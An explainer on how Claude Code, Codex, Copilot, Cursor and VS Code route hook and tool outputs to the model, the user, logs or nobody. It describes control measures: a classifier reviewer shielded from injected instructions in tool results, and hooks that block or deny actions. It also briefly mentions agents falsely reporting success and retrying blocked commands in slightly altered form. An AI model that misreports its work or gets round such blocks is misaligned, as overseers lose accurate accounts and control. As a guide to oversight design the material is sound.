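# Information flow from tools to users and to language models in agent harnesses

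## What is an agent harness, and who can read what passes through it?

An agent harness is the software that runs a language model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks such as repairing a program. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command. The harness supplies those abilities and determines which results the model receives, which appear on someone's screen, and which are discarded. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two harnesses for programming.

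Anthropic's *Glossary*, as of September 2026, calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. The word has other uses, which de Macedo (2026) traces in *What makes a harness a harness* from draught-horse tack to the rigs programmers use to test code, and then to the suites that grade AI models after they finish their work. An *agent* harness acts during the work, and de Macedo sets four conditions for it: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings; active management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, likewise treat an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness into six components.

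De Macedo's test is a little strict for questions about information flow. A crude wrapper that sends the whole history back to the model fails the condition on managing input, yet it still sends some outputs to the model and some to the user. We can define the harness more loosely as whatever software builds the model's input, executes its requests and shows its work to people.

### How text becomes an action

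*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's harness, Codex. Codex first assembles a list: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which files and networks commands may access, the current folder, and finally the user's message. This material is the model's *context*, the text and other content it receives in one request. The model has no other information apart from its training.

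The model then produces either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request for an action. In Bolin's example, the call names a tool, `shell`, and a command, `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. The harness then runs the command and adds three items to the list: a record of the model's reasoning, the call itself and the *tool result*, here the text of the file. It sends the longer list back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

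As of January 2026, Codex sent the entire list with every request. OpenAI's server lets a request refer back to an earlier response, but Bolin explains that Codex did not use this feature, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who want OpenAI to retain none of their data. So if the harness leaves an output off the list, the model does not receive it on the next request and could look it up only by calling another tool.

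A program that the harness runs can return information through several routes, called *channels*. It has two text outputs, *stdout* for results and *stderr* for errors, and it returns a number, its *exit code*, when it finishes. Many harnesses treat 0 as success and 2 as an instruction to block an action. A named field in JSON, a common format for structured data, is also a channel. Tools can come from outside the harness. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard that applications use to connect language models to external tools and data.

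The *user* is the person who instructs the agent and reads its interface, and the *operator* is the person or team that configures and deploys the harness. A programmer working alone is both, but in a large company one team may configure the harness for hundreds of users.

An operator's most direct instrument is the *hook*, which is a script, web endpoint or model prompt that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before or after a tool call, whether or not the model would have chosen to. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* (September 2026) explains that hooks run outside the agent's context. This saves space there, but the model receives information about what a hook did only if the harness passes it on.

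Hooks in coding agents are a recent feature. Anthropic had documented them for Claude Code by July 2025, when seven events could trigger a hook and all hooks were shell commands. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* of November 2026 lists 33 events and five kinds of hook. OpenAI made hooks generally available in Codex on 14 May 2026, according to *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post. SiliconANGLE (2026), a trade news site, reported the rollout on the same day. Vaughan counts five events in the Codex documentation of April and ten after the May releases. Claude Code also changed where it sends hook output. In July 2025, a user could read what a successful hook had printed by opening the transcript view. By November 2026, Claude Code sent that text only to a debug log for most events.

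In long sessions, the context can approach its maximum size, and the harness then performs *compaction*, replacing earlier conversation with a summary. The main agent can also hand part of the work to a *subagent*, a second model run with its own context. The main agent receives only a report from the subagent.

### Who can receive an output

An output can reach the model, the user's screen, the saved transcript, telemetry, another model, or none of these. If it reaches one of them, it may or may not reach the others.

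The *transcript* is the harness's saved record of a session. Anthropic warns that Claude Code writes this file with some delay, so a hook that reads it mid-turn may miss the latest messages. *Telemetry* is the record of events and tool runs that the harness sends to a monitoring system outside the session. Claude Code gives hooks the same identifier for each user prompt that it includes in telemetry, so an operator can match a hook's log to the prompt that triggered it.

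Another model can be a subagent or a reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model checks actions in the user's place. Anthropic removes tool results from the reviewer's input so that hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file cannot manipulate it directly. As a result, the reviewer judges an action without reading the material that led the agent to propose it. As of September 2026, auto mode was the default starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans.

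Some output reaches neither the model nor the user by default. If a hook succeeds but prints a warning to stderr, Claude never receives the warning, and a person can read it only with debug logging switched on. Claude Code also discards the output of most hooks that it cancels for exceeding their time limit.

Conversely, the model can receive content that people cannot read. Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back to OpenAI's server partly in encrypted form, alongside a readable summary, and Bolin reports that Codex's automatic compaction also produces an encrypted item. A user with a copy of every request that left the machine still could not read everything the model received.

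### One edit, one reformat, one test run

Two of Anthropic's examples can be combined into one case. In the first, a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the second, from *Automate actions with hooks* (November 2026), a hook runs Prettier, a program that formats code, on every file Claude edits.

The model first requests `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and adds the result, three failures, to the context. The model reads the source file and the test file. Suppose it then requests an edit whose new lines put text in single quotation marks. The harness writes those lines to disk.

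The hook now runs. The harness passes it a short record of the tool call, the hook extracts the file's path, and Prettier rewrites the file. Prettier's default settings change the single quotation marks to double ones. The hook exits with code 0, and Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation. The model requests `npm test` again, the result shows that all three tests pass, and the model ends with "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

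That sentence is true, and the tests ran on the reformatted file. But the file on disk now has double quotation marks where the edit in the model's context has single ones. The tests cannot expose the difference because the choice of quotation mark does not change how the program behaves. If the user asked the model to repeat the lines it had added, it could quote them as it wrote them and be wrong about the file. A later edit that searched for the single-quoted text would find no match.

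A harness can close this gap by detecting that the file has changed and inserting a *system reminder*, a tagged block of text that goes into the model's context but does not appear as a chat message. The operator could also write the hook to return a note to the model. Without a step like these, the model isn't told about the change, though it can still reopen the file and check.

The table lists the outputs in this example and a few that a longer session would add. It is based on Claude Code's documentation from September to November 2026.

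| Output | Does the main model receive it? | Who else might? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's closing message | Yes, as history in later requests | The user; the transcript |
| A tool call, such as the edit | Yes, as history | The user or a reviewer model; hooks; the transcript; telemetry |
| A tool result, such as the test output | Yes | The user; hooks that run after the tool; the transcript; telemetry; but not auto mode's reviewer |
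| Text that the successful formatter prints | No | The debug log, if it is on; otherwise nobody |
| A hook's reason for blocking a tool call | Yes, as the tool's error | The transcript |
| A subagent's intermediate steps | No, only its final response | The subagent; hooks that fire on its tool calls |

### Three things "the model knows" can mean

People say that a model knows what it did in a session, and they can mean quite different things by it.

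The fact may be in the model's present context, as the report of three passes is after the second test run. The model can then use it directly, but won't necessarily do so. De Macedo points to research in which useful information gets diluted in a long accumulated history and the model performs worse.

The fact may also have been in an earlier context and since been removed. In Claude Code, compaction clears older tool outputs first and then summarizes the conversation. If that happens after the repair, the original error messages may be gone, leaving the model with only what the summary kept of them. The full text may well survive in the transcript, where a person can find it and the model could read it again if the harness gives it access. Anthropic notes that when a user resumes a saved session, the harness restores the context from the previous turns, so the facts in it are available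 to the model again.

Lastly, the fact may never have been in any context, so the model can only infer it. If the model opens `auth.ts` again and finds double quotation marks, it might conclude that a formatter had run, or equally that the user had changed the file by hand. Even if the model knew about the formatter, it couldn't be sure whether other files had been formatted, because this hook runs only after the file-editing tools, and the model can also change files through shell commands.

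A model can infer even less from the absence of a message. Suppose a hook is meant to check every command against a security policy, but the path to its script contains a typo. Anthropic warns that such a hook never runs and that, under the default settings, the command goes ahead and the user gets an error notice. A model that assumed the command had passed the check because nothing stopped it would be wrong.

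### Approving an action, relying on an account

For a user who approves actions one at a time, the routing determines what each approval covers. After the user approves a tool call, hooks may do further work that the approval prompt never mentioned. This is harmless when the hook is a formatter, but Anthropic warned in 2025 that a hook can modify or delete any file the user's account can access. A hook can also answer the approval prompt for the user, in which case Claude Code shows a one-line notice where the dialog would have appeared.

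An operator usually reads the agent's closing message after the run. That message can be wrong because the model misstated something in its context or because the information was never there, and the two errors look the same to the operator. De Macedo's paper describes an agent that meets an obstacle and reports a success that did not happen. The paper defines this problem but gives no figures on how often it occurs. It sensibly recommends checking the actual state with ordinary code, because telling the model not to report false successes is the weakest control.

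Instructions to report honestly are even less effective when the context lacked the fact, because they cannot supply information the harness never delivered. The operator then has to change how the harness routes information or consult a record that does not depend on the model's account. Anthropic describes a simple way to create such a record, using a hook that appends each successful shell command to a file, regardless of what the model later writes about the command.

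## Which hook outputs in Claude Code reach the model, and which reach the user?

In Claude Code, a hook's output can go to the model, the user, both or neither, depending on the hook's exit code, the event that triggered it and the channel it writes to. For example, when a hook exits with code 2, its stderr text goes to Claude if the hook was checking a tool call, but only to the user if it was checking a prompt.

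Anthropic's hooks reference of November 2026 gives the rules event by event, and a fair number of events have a rule of their own.

### Exit codes and printed text

When a shell-command hook exits with 0, its stdout normally goes only to the debug log, as the formatter's did.

For four events, unlike the others, Claude Code adds a hook's plain stdout to the model's context. `UserPromptSubmit` fires before a submitted prompt reaches the model, `UserPromptExpansion` when a typed command such as `/deploy` expands into a longer prompt, `SessionStart` when a session begins or resumes, and `PostModelSwitch` after the session changes to another model. For example, if a `SessionStart` hook prints the name of the current code branch, Claude will have it before the first prompt. The user may not know this happened. On `UserPromptSubmit`, at least, the added text produces no visible entry in the conversation,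 and Anthropic recommends checking the debug log to confirm delivery.

`PreCompact` fires before compaction. Claude Code uses the hook's stdout as instructions for the summary, so the output affects what the model later has in its context.

No event has a similar exception for a successful hook's stderr. This can confuse script authors, because many command-line programs write warnings to stderr and still exit with 0.

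When a hook exits with code 2, its stderr becomes the message that accompanies the block. On `PreToolUse`, which fires before a tool call, Claude receives that message as the tool's error, with a prefix naming the event, the tool and the hook's command. `PostToolUse` fires after a tool call succeeds, so the hook can't block the call, but Claude still receives the stderr. Anthropic recommends exit code 2 there to send the model a warning. `Stop` fires when the agent has finished responding. Exit code 2 makes the agent continue, and the agent receives the stderr as the reason. To prevent an endless loop, Claude Code ends the turn anyway if stop hooks have already extended it eight times in a row without Claude calling a tool.

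In all of these cases the model can act on the message by choosing another command, repairing the file or finishing the missing work. When a `UserPromptSubmit` hook blocks a prompt, the prompt never reaches the model, so it makes sense that the user receives the stderr instead. By default the notice also repeats the prompt. This reasoning doesn't explain `SessionStart`, though. A `SessionStart` hook can't block anything, and a warning about the environment could often help a model starting work, yet Claude Code shows the stderr only to the user, as an error notice.

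Any other exit code normally counts as a non-blocking error. On events such as `PreToolUse`, the action proceeds and the user sees a notice with the first line of stderr. The full stderr text goes to the debug log if logging is on. Exit code 1 is treated this way even though it is the conventional Unix code for failure, so a policy check that exits with 1 doesn't enforce the policy.

Since version 2.1.295, an operator can set `onFailure` to `"block"` on a shell-command or web-endpoint hook, which makes a failure act like exit code 2 on most events. This also changes who receives the failure message. If a `PreToolUse` hook's script is missing, the user gets a notice by default. With `"block"`, Claude gets the failure as the tool's error, including the output of the program that couldn't find the script.

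Exit code 2 doesn't always block. On `Stop` and a few other events, Claude Code treats it as an ordinary failure if the hook prints nothing to stdout and its stderr reports a missing file. Otherwise, a mistyped path could keep sending the model back to work on a problem it can't fix.

The table lists the recipients of hook output for selected events. It covers only shell-command hooks that the operator hasn't set to run in the background. The last column is for `systemMessage`, a JSON field that normally carries a message to the user.

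| Event | When it fires | Plain stdout, exit 0 | Stderr, exit 2 | `systemMessage` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `UserPromptSubmit` | Before the model receives a prompt | Model | User | User |
| `SessionStart` | When a session begins or resumes | Model | User | User |
| `PostModelSwitch` | After the session changes model | Model | User | User |
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | Debug log | Model | User |
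| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call succeeds | Debug log | Model | User |
| `PostToolBatch` | After a group of parallel tool calls | Debug log | User, and the model if the conversation continues | User |
| `Stop` | When the agent finishes responding | Debug log | Model | User |
| `PreCompact` | Before compaction | Instructions for the summary | User, for a manual compaction | Nobody |
| `CwdChanged` | After a command changes the working folder | Debug log | User | User, as a brief terminal notification |
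| `DirectoryAdded` | After the user adds a folder with `/add-dir` | Debug log | Debug log | Model |
| `ConfigChange` | When a settings file changes | Debug log | Nobody; Claude Code logs the block | Nobody |
| `SessionEnd` | When the session ends | Debug log | User | Nobody |

### The JSON fields

For more control than an exit code offers, a hook can print a JSON object to stdout and exit with 0. The object's fields have different recipients, so one hook can send separate messages to the model and the user.

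Anthropic's guide to hooks in the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building Claude Code's harness into other software, includes an example hook that blocks writes to files under `/etc`, where Unix systems keep their configuration. The hook puts the explanation for Claude in `permissionDecisionReason` and the explanation for the user in `systemMessage`.

`systemMessage` is the standard way to address the user, but more than a dozen of the 33 events discard it, including `Notification`, `SessionEnd` and both compaction events. When an application runs the session without a terminal, it receives the message as data. Until version 2.1.227, a fairly recent release, the SDK's message stream carried hook output only for `SessionStart` and `Setup` (an event for one-time preparation), unless the application had asked for a fuller record of hook activity. Anthropic still says only that a `systemMessage`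 "can" appear in the stream, and advises applications that need a reliable record of hook decisions to log them separately.

Claude Code sends `additionalContext` to the model. It wraps the string in a system reminder and inserts it where the hook fired, so on a tool event it appears next to the tool result. If several hooks return `additionalContext` for the same event, Claude receives all of it. On `SubagentStart`, which fires when Claude starts a subagent, the text goes to the subagent, not the main agent. To tell the main agent something after a subagent returns, an operator has to use a `PostToolUse` hook on the tool that launched the subagent.

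Claude Code also saves this text in the transcript. When a user resumes the session, Claude Code replays the saved text for earlier turns without rerunning the hooks that produced it, so details such as a time or code version may be out of date. `SessionStart` hooks do run again and can refresh what they supplied.

The `reason` field accompanies a decision to block. Who receives it depends on the event, much as it does for stderr on exit code 2. When a `Stop` hook keeps the agent working, Claude receives the `reason`. When a `UserPromptSubmit` hook rejects a prompt, the `reason` is shown to the user and stays out of the context. If a hook exits with code 2 and also prints a JSON decision to block, Claude Code uses the `reason` from the JSON instead of stderr.

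When a `PreToolUse` hook denies a tool call, the reason in `permissionDecisionReason` also goes to Claude. `PreModelSwitch` fires before the session changes to a model that the user or an application has requested. If a hook refuses the change, the reason in `permissionDecisionReason` goes to the user instead.

`stopReason` accompanies `continue: false`, which stops Claude altogether. The user sees the `stopReason` message first, for example "Build failed, fix errors before continuing". The message also stays in the conversation, so Claude receives it if someone continues the session.

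`terminalSequence` contains a terminal control code, such as one that raises a desktop notification, sets the window title or rings the bell. Hooks can't write these codes to the terminal themselves on macOS and Linux, so Claude Code writes them instead, but only if they are on a short list of permitted codes. The field works on some events that discard `systemMessage`, including `Notification`. It does nothing in a non-interactive run because no interface is on screen.

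A `SessionStart` hook can also return a rarer field, `initialUserMessage`, in non-interactive mode. Claude Code uses the string as the first user message of the session, and any prompt the operator supplied comes second.

Claude Code reads all of these fields only if it recognises the output as JSON. For a hook that isn't running in the background, stdout must contain one JSON object and nothing else except whitespace. If the user's shell profile prints a greeting every time a shell starts, the greeting comes before the object and Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text. On `PostToolUse`, plain text goes to the debug log, so a `systemMessage` ends up there. On `UserPromptSubmit`, plain text goes into the model's context, so Claude would receive a warning meant for the user, as raw JSON, and the user wouldn't receive it.

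If a `PreToolUse` hook exits with code 1 but prints a valid JSON object, Claude Code normally ignores the exit code and applies the object's fields. Exit code 2, however, blocks the call even if the JSON would allow it.

Web-endpoint hooks use the same JSON fields but have no stdout or stderr. Claude Code treats a successful response containing plain text as an error and doesn't add the text to the context on any event. If an operator replaced a `UserPromptSubmit` script with a web service that returned the same plain sentence, the model would no longer receive it.

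### Exceptions to the usual recipients

In most of the cases so far, `systemMessage` goes to the user, `additionalContext` goes to the model, and a blocking message goes to whichever of the two can act on it. Several documented behaviours are exceptions.

Running a hook in the background changes who receives its output. An operator can set `async: true` on a slow shell-command hook so that Claude keeps working while it runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then delivers both `additionalContext` and `systemMessage` to Claude on a later turn and shows neither to the user. It also hides the notice that the hook has finished unless the user turns on verbose mode. Suppose a team has a test hook that reports failures to the developer through `systemMessage`. If someone moves that hook to the background to save time, the failures will go to Claude instead of the developer, even though the hook's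 script hasn't changed.

In the Agent SDK, a callback (a hook written as a function inside the application) can also let the agent continue without waiting, but the callback's output then can't add anything to the context. Anthropic recommends this option only for side effects such as logging.

`DirectoryAdded` redirects `systemMessage` even without a background setting. When the user adds a folder with `/add-dir`, Claude Code gives the message to Claude as context on the next turn, and the user sees at most a count of failed hooks. If an application adds the folder through the SDK, the message goes only to the debug log.

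Some hooks can block an action without the user being told why. A `ConfigChange` hook can stop an edited settings file from taking effect, for instance to prevent a project from loosening its own security rules. Claude Code then keeps the old settings and notifies neither the user nor Claude, even if the hook supplied a reason. A developer who had made the edit would have to search the debug log to learn why it had no effect. Hooks can't block changes to an organisation's managed policy. Similarly, when an MCP server requests information from the user, an `Elicitation` hook can decline on the user's behalf. The server receives the refusal, but neither the server nor the user gets the hook's explanation.

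`PermissionRequest` fires when Claude Code is about to ask the user for approval. If a hook on this event exits with code 2, Claude Code discards its stderr and continues with the approval process as if the hook had made no decision. To deny the request, the hook must return a JSON decision. It is easy to use exit code 2 here by mistake, because the same script would block the tool call on `PreToolUse`.

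A prompt-based hook uses a Claude model to judge the event, and the model returns `ok: false` with a reason if it rejects it. When a shell script denies a tool call, Claude receives the reason and can try something else, but when a prompt-based hook denies one on `PreToolUse`, the turn ends by default and the reason appears in the chat as a warning to the user. If the operator sets `continueOnBlock: true`, Claude Code instead returns the reason to Claude as a tool error and the turn continues. `PostToolUse` has the same default and the same setting.

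`continueOnBlock` doesn't apply to every event or hook type. On `Stop`, a refusal ordinarily goes back to Claude as its next instruction whether or not the setting is on, because a refusal there means the agent should keep working. On `UserPromptSubmit` and `PostToolBatch`, a refusal always ends the turn with a warning. Agent-based hooks, an experimental type in which a subagent can inspect files before deciding, don't have the field and behave as though it were on.

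If an operator replaces a script with a prompt-based hook that enforces the same policy, the agent may stop at refusals it used to work around. This is arguably the safer default because a person can review the refusal before the agent tries again, though in an unattended run there may be nobody to review it.

### A note for the permission reviewer

A `PostToolUse` hook can use the `classifierContext` field to send a short note about a tool result to auto mode's classifier, and not to Claude. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so the note might tell it which database a query's output came from. It treats notes from hooks configured in Claude Code as unverified and checks any claim of user approval against the user's own messages. When an SDK callback relays a user's statement during a live session, the classifier may give it more weight. Claude Code limits the notes on each tool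 call to 2,000 characters across all hooks, and drops notes on file reads and searches because the classifier's record omits those calls. Anthropic warns against copying untrusted tool output into the field.

### One warning through six channels

Suppose an operator has a `PostToolUse` hook that runs a project's tests after each edit. The test database is down, so the test program skips every test, and the hook needs to report "tests were skipped". There are six straightforward ways to send this message.

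1. The hook prints the warning to stdout and exits with 0. It goes to the debug log, and neither Claude nor the user receives it.
2. The hook prints it to stderr and exits with 0. Claude doesn't receive it, and the user can find it only with debug logging on.
3. The hook prints it to stderr and exits with 1. The user sees an error notice containing the warning. Claude doesn't receive it and continues working.
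4. The hook prints it to stderr and exits with 2. Claude receives the warning. The edit stays in place because the tool has already run.
5. The hook exits with 0 and returns the warning as `systemMessage`. The user sees it and Claude doesn't.
6. The hook exits with 0 and returns it as `additionalContext`. Claude receives it beside the result of the edit, and no chat message appears for the user.

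Two of the six outputs reach nobody in the session, two are for the user and two are for Claude. If the hook uses the first, second, third or fifth, Claude could finish the task without learning that the tests hadn't run. If it uses the sixth, Claude learns this, but the user has to rely on Claude to mention it.

The dependable way to inform both the user and the model is to return `systemMessage` and `additionalContext` in the same JSON object. The hook's author has to write the warning twice, and because Claude Code treats the two strings separately, a careless edit to one would leave the user and the model with different accounts of the same test run.

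The answers change if the operator attaches the script to `UserPromptSubmit`. The first method then gives the warning to Claude, because Claude Code adds plain stdout from that event to the context. The fourth gives it to the user but also blocks the prompt, which is excessive for a notice about skipped tests. If the operator leaves the hook on `PostToolUse` but runs it in the background, the fifth method gives the warning to Claude but not to the user.

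### When the output is too long

Hook output sent through the right channel may still not reach Claude in full. Claude Code caps `additionalContext` at 10,000 characters. If a hook runs a linter, a program that reports style errors and likely bugs in code, and returns 14,000 characters of its output in that field, Claude Code saves the text to a file in the session directory. It then gives Claude the file's path and a preview of at most the first 2,000 characters.

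That is about a seventh of the text. If each of the linter's reports took 100 characters, there would be 140 of them and Claude would receive 20. It can open the file to read the rest, but Claude Code doesn't prompt it to. A model that fixed those 20 problems and reported the lint errors as fixed would be wrong about the other 120.

Claude receives a 10,000-character string in full, but if the linter finds one more problem and pushes the string over the limit, Claude receives at most 2,000 characters. The model can therefore get less information about a project with more problems. Operators can't raise the limit with a setting.

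Hook authors can work around the length limit by splitting output across several hooks, because Claude Code measures each string separately, even when the hooks respond to the same event. Two hooks that each return 7,000 characters would deliver all 14,000. It is probably better to have the script start with the number of problems and the most serious ones. Linters often list problems in file order, so the first 2,000 characters may leave out the most serious ones.

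The same cap applies to `systemMessage` and to plain stdout. For `PreCompact`, Claude Code cuts the text at the limit and adds a marker instead of saving a file. Anthropic's list of capped strings doesn't include stderr or `reason`, so it doesn't show what happens to a 14,000-character explanation for a blocked tool call.

### What Anthropic has added since July 2025

Anthropic's July 2025 documentation had a much shorter set of rules. It listed `continue`, `stopReason`, `suppressOutput`, `decision` and `reason` as the JSON fields for hooks, and did not include `systemMessage`, `additionalContext`, `terminalSequence` or `classifierContext`.

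Exit code 2 already sent a hook's stderr to Claude on `PreToolUse`, `PostToolUse` and `Stop`, and to the user on `UserPromptSubmit`. But after a successful tool call, a hook could get a message to Claude only by exiting with 2 or by returning a "block" decision, even though the tool had already run. The later `additionalContext` field lets a hook give Claude information without presenting it as an error.

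Anthropic's page was also inconsistent about stdout. It stated that Claude Code does not see stdout from a hook that exits with 0, but a later example used a `UserPromptSubmit` hook that prints the current time to add it to the context. The 2026 reference resolves this by naming the events for which stdout reaches Claude.

Two old fields kept their names but changed their effect. `suppressOutput` used to hide a hook's stdout from the transcript view, but Claude Code now accepts the field and ignores it. The more important change is to `stopReason`, which Anthropic described in 2025 as a message for the user that Claude would not see. By November 2026, Claude could receive it when the conversation continued, so an operator with a hook from 2025 should check whether its stop messages contain anything meant only for a person.

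## Do other agent harnesses divide hook outputs the same way?

Other harnesses also let a hook send separate messages to the user and the model, and many use Claude Code's field names. But fields with the same name don't always go to the same recipient. A hook's explanation of a refusal may reach the model in one harness but only the user, or nobody, in another.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Agent Hook Convergence*, counted five terminal-based coding agents with hooks by June 2026. One is Google's Gemini CLI, which gained hooks in version 0.26.0 and has events called `BeforeTool` and `AfterTool`. Vaughan reports that all five harnesses pass the hook a JSON object and that the hook's exit code affects what the harness does next. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026, Codex sets a variable named `CLAUDE_PLUGIN_ROOT` so that existing plugins keep working. This makes it hard to believe, at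 least of Codex, that the makers arrived at the design independently, as Vaughan thinks.

A hook written and tested for Claude Code may also run in a harness its author never tried, without anyone moving the file. GitHub explains in its hooks reference (November 2026) that Copilot CLI, the terminal version of its coding agent, reads the `.claude/settings.json` file in a repository. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can load Claude Code's hooks too, according to Cursor's *Hooks* (September 2026).

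In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, the rules depend on which harness the user selects from a menu for each session. The Copilot harness, which VS Code shares with Copilot CLI, follows GitHub's rules. Claude sessions follow Anthropic's rules, and Codex sessions follow OpenAI's. An older harness called Local has its own rules, described in VS Code's *Legacy Local hooks reference*. VS Code will drop Local in February 2027.

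The table compares four harnesses, using their makers' documentation from May 2026 for Codex, September for Cursor, and November for Copilot and Local.

| Harness | Field for the user | Field for the model | Reason for denying a tool call | Exit code 2 | Events with no documented field for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | `systemMessage` | `additionalContext`; plain stdout on three events | `permissionDecisionReason`; OpenAI names no recipient | Denies a pending call; after a call, sends stderr as feedback | `PreCompact`, `PostCompact` |
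| Cursor | `user_message` | `agent_message` with a denial; `additional_context` after a tool call or at session start | One field for each recipient | Blocks; Cursor names no recipient for stderr | `beforeSubmitPrompt`, `beforeReadFile`, `afterFileEdit`, `postToolUseFailure`, `preCompact` and others |
| Copilot | Progress lines, in the CLI | `additionalContext` | The model | Denies a pending call; on most other events, shows stderr to the user and continues | `userPromptSubmitted`, `preCompact`, `errorOccurred`, `sessionEnd` |
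| VS Code Local | `systemMessage` | `additionalContext` | The user | Blocks and gives stderr to the model | `UserPromptSubmit`, `PreCompact`, except through exit code 2 |

### One name, several recipients

The harnesses differ most clearly in how they handle `permissionDecisionReason`. Claude Code and Copilot give it to the model, while VS Code's Local harness shows it to the user. A developer who switches a session from Local to Copilot therefore changes who receives the text, without changing the hook or leaving the editor.

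This will matter to teams that leave Local before February. A reason such as "ask the security team for access" makes sense to a developer, but in Copilot the agent receives it and may have no way to ask anyone. A reason written for an agent, such as "use the staging database instead", doesn't help much if Local shows it only to a person.

Local also refuses a call if the hook exits with code 2, but then the harness gives the hook's stderr to the model instead of the user. To inform both, a hook can return `permissionDecisionReason` for the user and `additionalContext` for the model in one object.

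Hook documentation usually specifies where a string goes but seldom rules out other destinations. VS Code's reference describes the denial reason as shown to the user, but the model may also receive it. We can only find out by inspecting the request sent to the model.

The sources disagree about `systemMessage` in Codex. OpenAI's May reference describes it as a warning shown in the interface or event stream, which would make it a message for people or for the application running Codex. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) says that Codex injects it into the context as a system-level annotation. That post is newer, since v0.148.0 came out on 17 August, and the behaviour may have changed after May.

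I'd still give OpenAI's account more weight. Vaughan also writes that hooks are off by default and that the first denial stops later hooks in the same group from running. According to OpenAI, hooks are on by default and matching hooks start at the same time. Vaughan may be describing changes in the software, or he may be mistaken.

The disagreement affects a hook Vaughan suggests, which scans each edit for passwords, denies any edit that contains one, and describes what it found in `systemMessage`. If OpenAI's account still holds, the agent would learn that the edit failed but not which line caused it. Putting the finding in `permissionDecisionReason` would be safer. OpenAI doesn't say who receives that field either, but Vaughan says a denied call returns an error to the agent, and his diagram of the scanner puts the finding in that error.

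Copilot's reference doesn't list `systemMessage`. A hook can show the user a message by printing a one-line JSON object of type `progress`, which Copilot CLI displays in its timeline and removes before reading the hook's actual output.

Cursor's output fields have clearer names, `user_message` and `agent_message`, which identify the recipient. But `agent_message` can still mislead, because the input to a `preToolUse` hook has a field with the same name that holds text from the agent, such as "Installing dependencies...". The spelling has also changed. Chacon, on the blog of the software company GitButler, shows hooks that return `userMessage` and `agentMessage`, and Cursor's current reference lists neither.

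Docker Agent, a harness from the company behind Docker containers, consumes a hook's additional context on most events that accept it. On `worktree_create`, it shows the context to the person at the command line instead.

### What breaks when a hook moves

A hook written for Claude Code might print today's date each time the user submits a prompt. Claude Code and Codex add the printed text to the model's context. Copilot drops everything that a script or web-endpoint hook returns on this event. Cursor accepts only a decision on whether to continue and a message for the user. The hook runs without error in all four harnesses, but the model doesn't get the date in Copilot or Cursor.

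Moving the hook to the start of the session doesn't entirely fix this. Copilot accepts `additionalContext` there, but only as JSON, and treats plain text as no output. Cursor also expects JSON, and its cloud agents don't run `sessionStart` hooks.

When a hook script written for Claude Code is moved to another harness, it may still block an action, but the agent may not receive the reason. The usual Claude Code script writes the reason to stderr and exits with code 2. Cursor also blocks the action on that exit code, which it describes as matching Claude Code, but its documentation puts the reason in a JSON field on stdout. In Copilot, exit code 2 also denies the call, and any JSON on stdout is merged into the decision. GitHub doesn't promise that the agent will receive the stderr text, and it states that Copilot ignores that text for `permissionRequest` hooks. An agent that knows only that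 a command failed might reasonably try a slightly different command with the same effect.

A more serious problem is that a hook meant to block a tool call in one harness may fail to block it in another. In Claude Code, `continue: false` halts the agent. As of May 2026, Codex treated a `PreToolUse` hook that returned this field as failed, reported a visible error, and ran the tool call anyway. It did the same when the hook returned `permissionDecision: "ask"` to request a person's approval.

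Harnesses handle `ask` differently. Copilot denies the call when nobody is available to answer, as in its cloud sessions. Cursor accepts the value for `preToolUse` but doesn't enforce it. *Capability Matrix*, from a project that translates one hook format into those of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, reports that `ask` stopped working in Cursor 2.4.21 and was still broken in 3.2.16. The project therefore converts it to a denial. The matrix also lists `ask` as working in Codex, which contradicts OpenAI's May reference.

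Harnesses also differ in how they handle ordinary failures. If a hook script that checks tool calls exits with code 1, Claude Code and Cursor let the call proceed by default, while Copilot denies it. If the hook times out, Copilot instead sends the call through the normal permission process, even if an administrator installed the hook as company policy.

The shape of the output can matter as much as the field names. Codex and Local read a denial from inside a `hookSpecificOutput` object, as Claude Code does, but GitHub documents the same fields at the top level for Copilot, which may not accept the nested form. Copilot also ignores the whole output if a hook prints two decision objects, or a stray line of text before one, so a denial printed this way has no effect if the hook exits with code 0.

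Some hooks lose their purpose because the new harness has no equivalent channel:

- A `PreCompact` hook can't guide the summary as it does in Claude Code. Codex ignores plain text there, Copilot treats the event as a notification only, and Cursor can at most show the user a message. An instruction to keep the list of failing tests would no longer have any effect.
- Cursor suggests running a formatter on `afterFileEdit`, but documents no output for that event. If the formatter changes quotation marks, as Prettier did in the earlier example, the hook can't tell the model. The operator would need a `postToolUse` hook, which can return `additional_context`.
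- A Claude Code policy that relies on a model's judgment may not run at all. As of May, Codex recognised prompt-based and agent-based hooks in a settings file but skipped them.

A hook can also run too often. Local accepts Claude Code's settings format but ignores the `matcher`, the pattern that limits a hook to certain tools. A hook meant to add a reminder after shell commands would then add it after every tool call, including file reads.

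Length limits also differ between harnesses. GitHub caps the context from `postToolUse` hooks at 10 KB in total, so splitting a long report across two hooks, which works in Claude Code, won't help in Copilot. According to Vaughan, Codex has an `additionalContextLimit` setting that lets the operator choose the limit or remove it.

Awesome Copilot, a collection of guides to GitHub's agent, claims that hook files work across Copilot CLI, VS Code and Claude Code without modification. That seems right only in that Copilot recognises the event names. Visual Studio Code's guide warns that a shared file location does not make a hook compatible, and that switching the language model does not test the migration, because the harness stays the same. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* describes an import tool that converts only what it can handle directly and can open a follow-up session for the rest.

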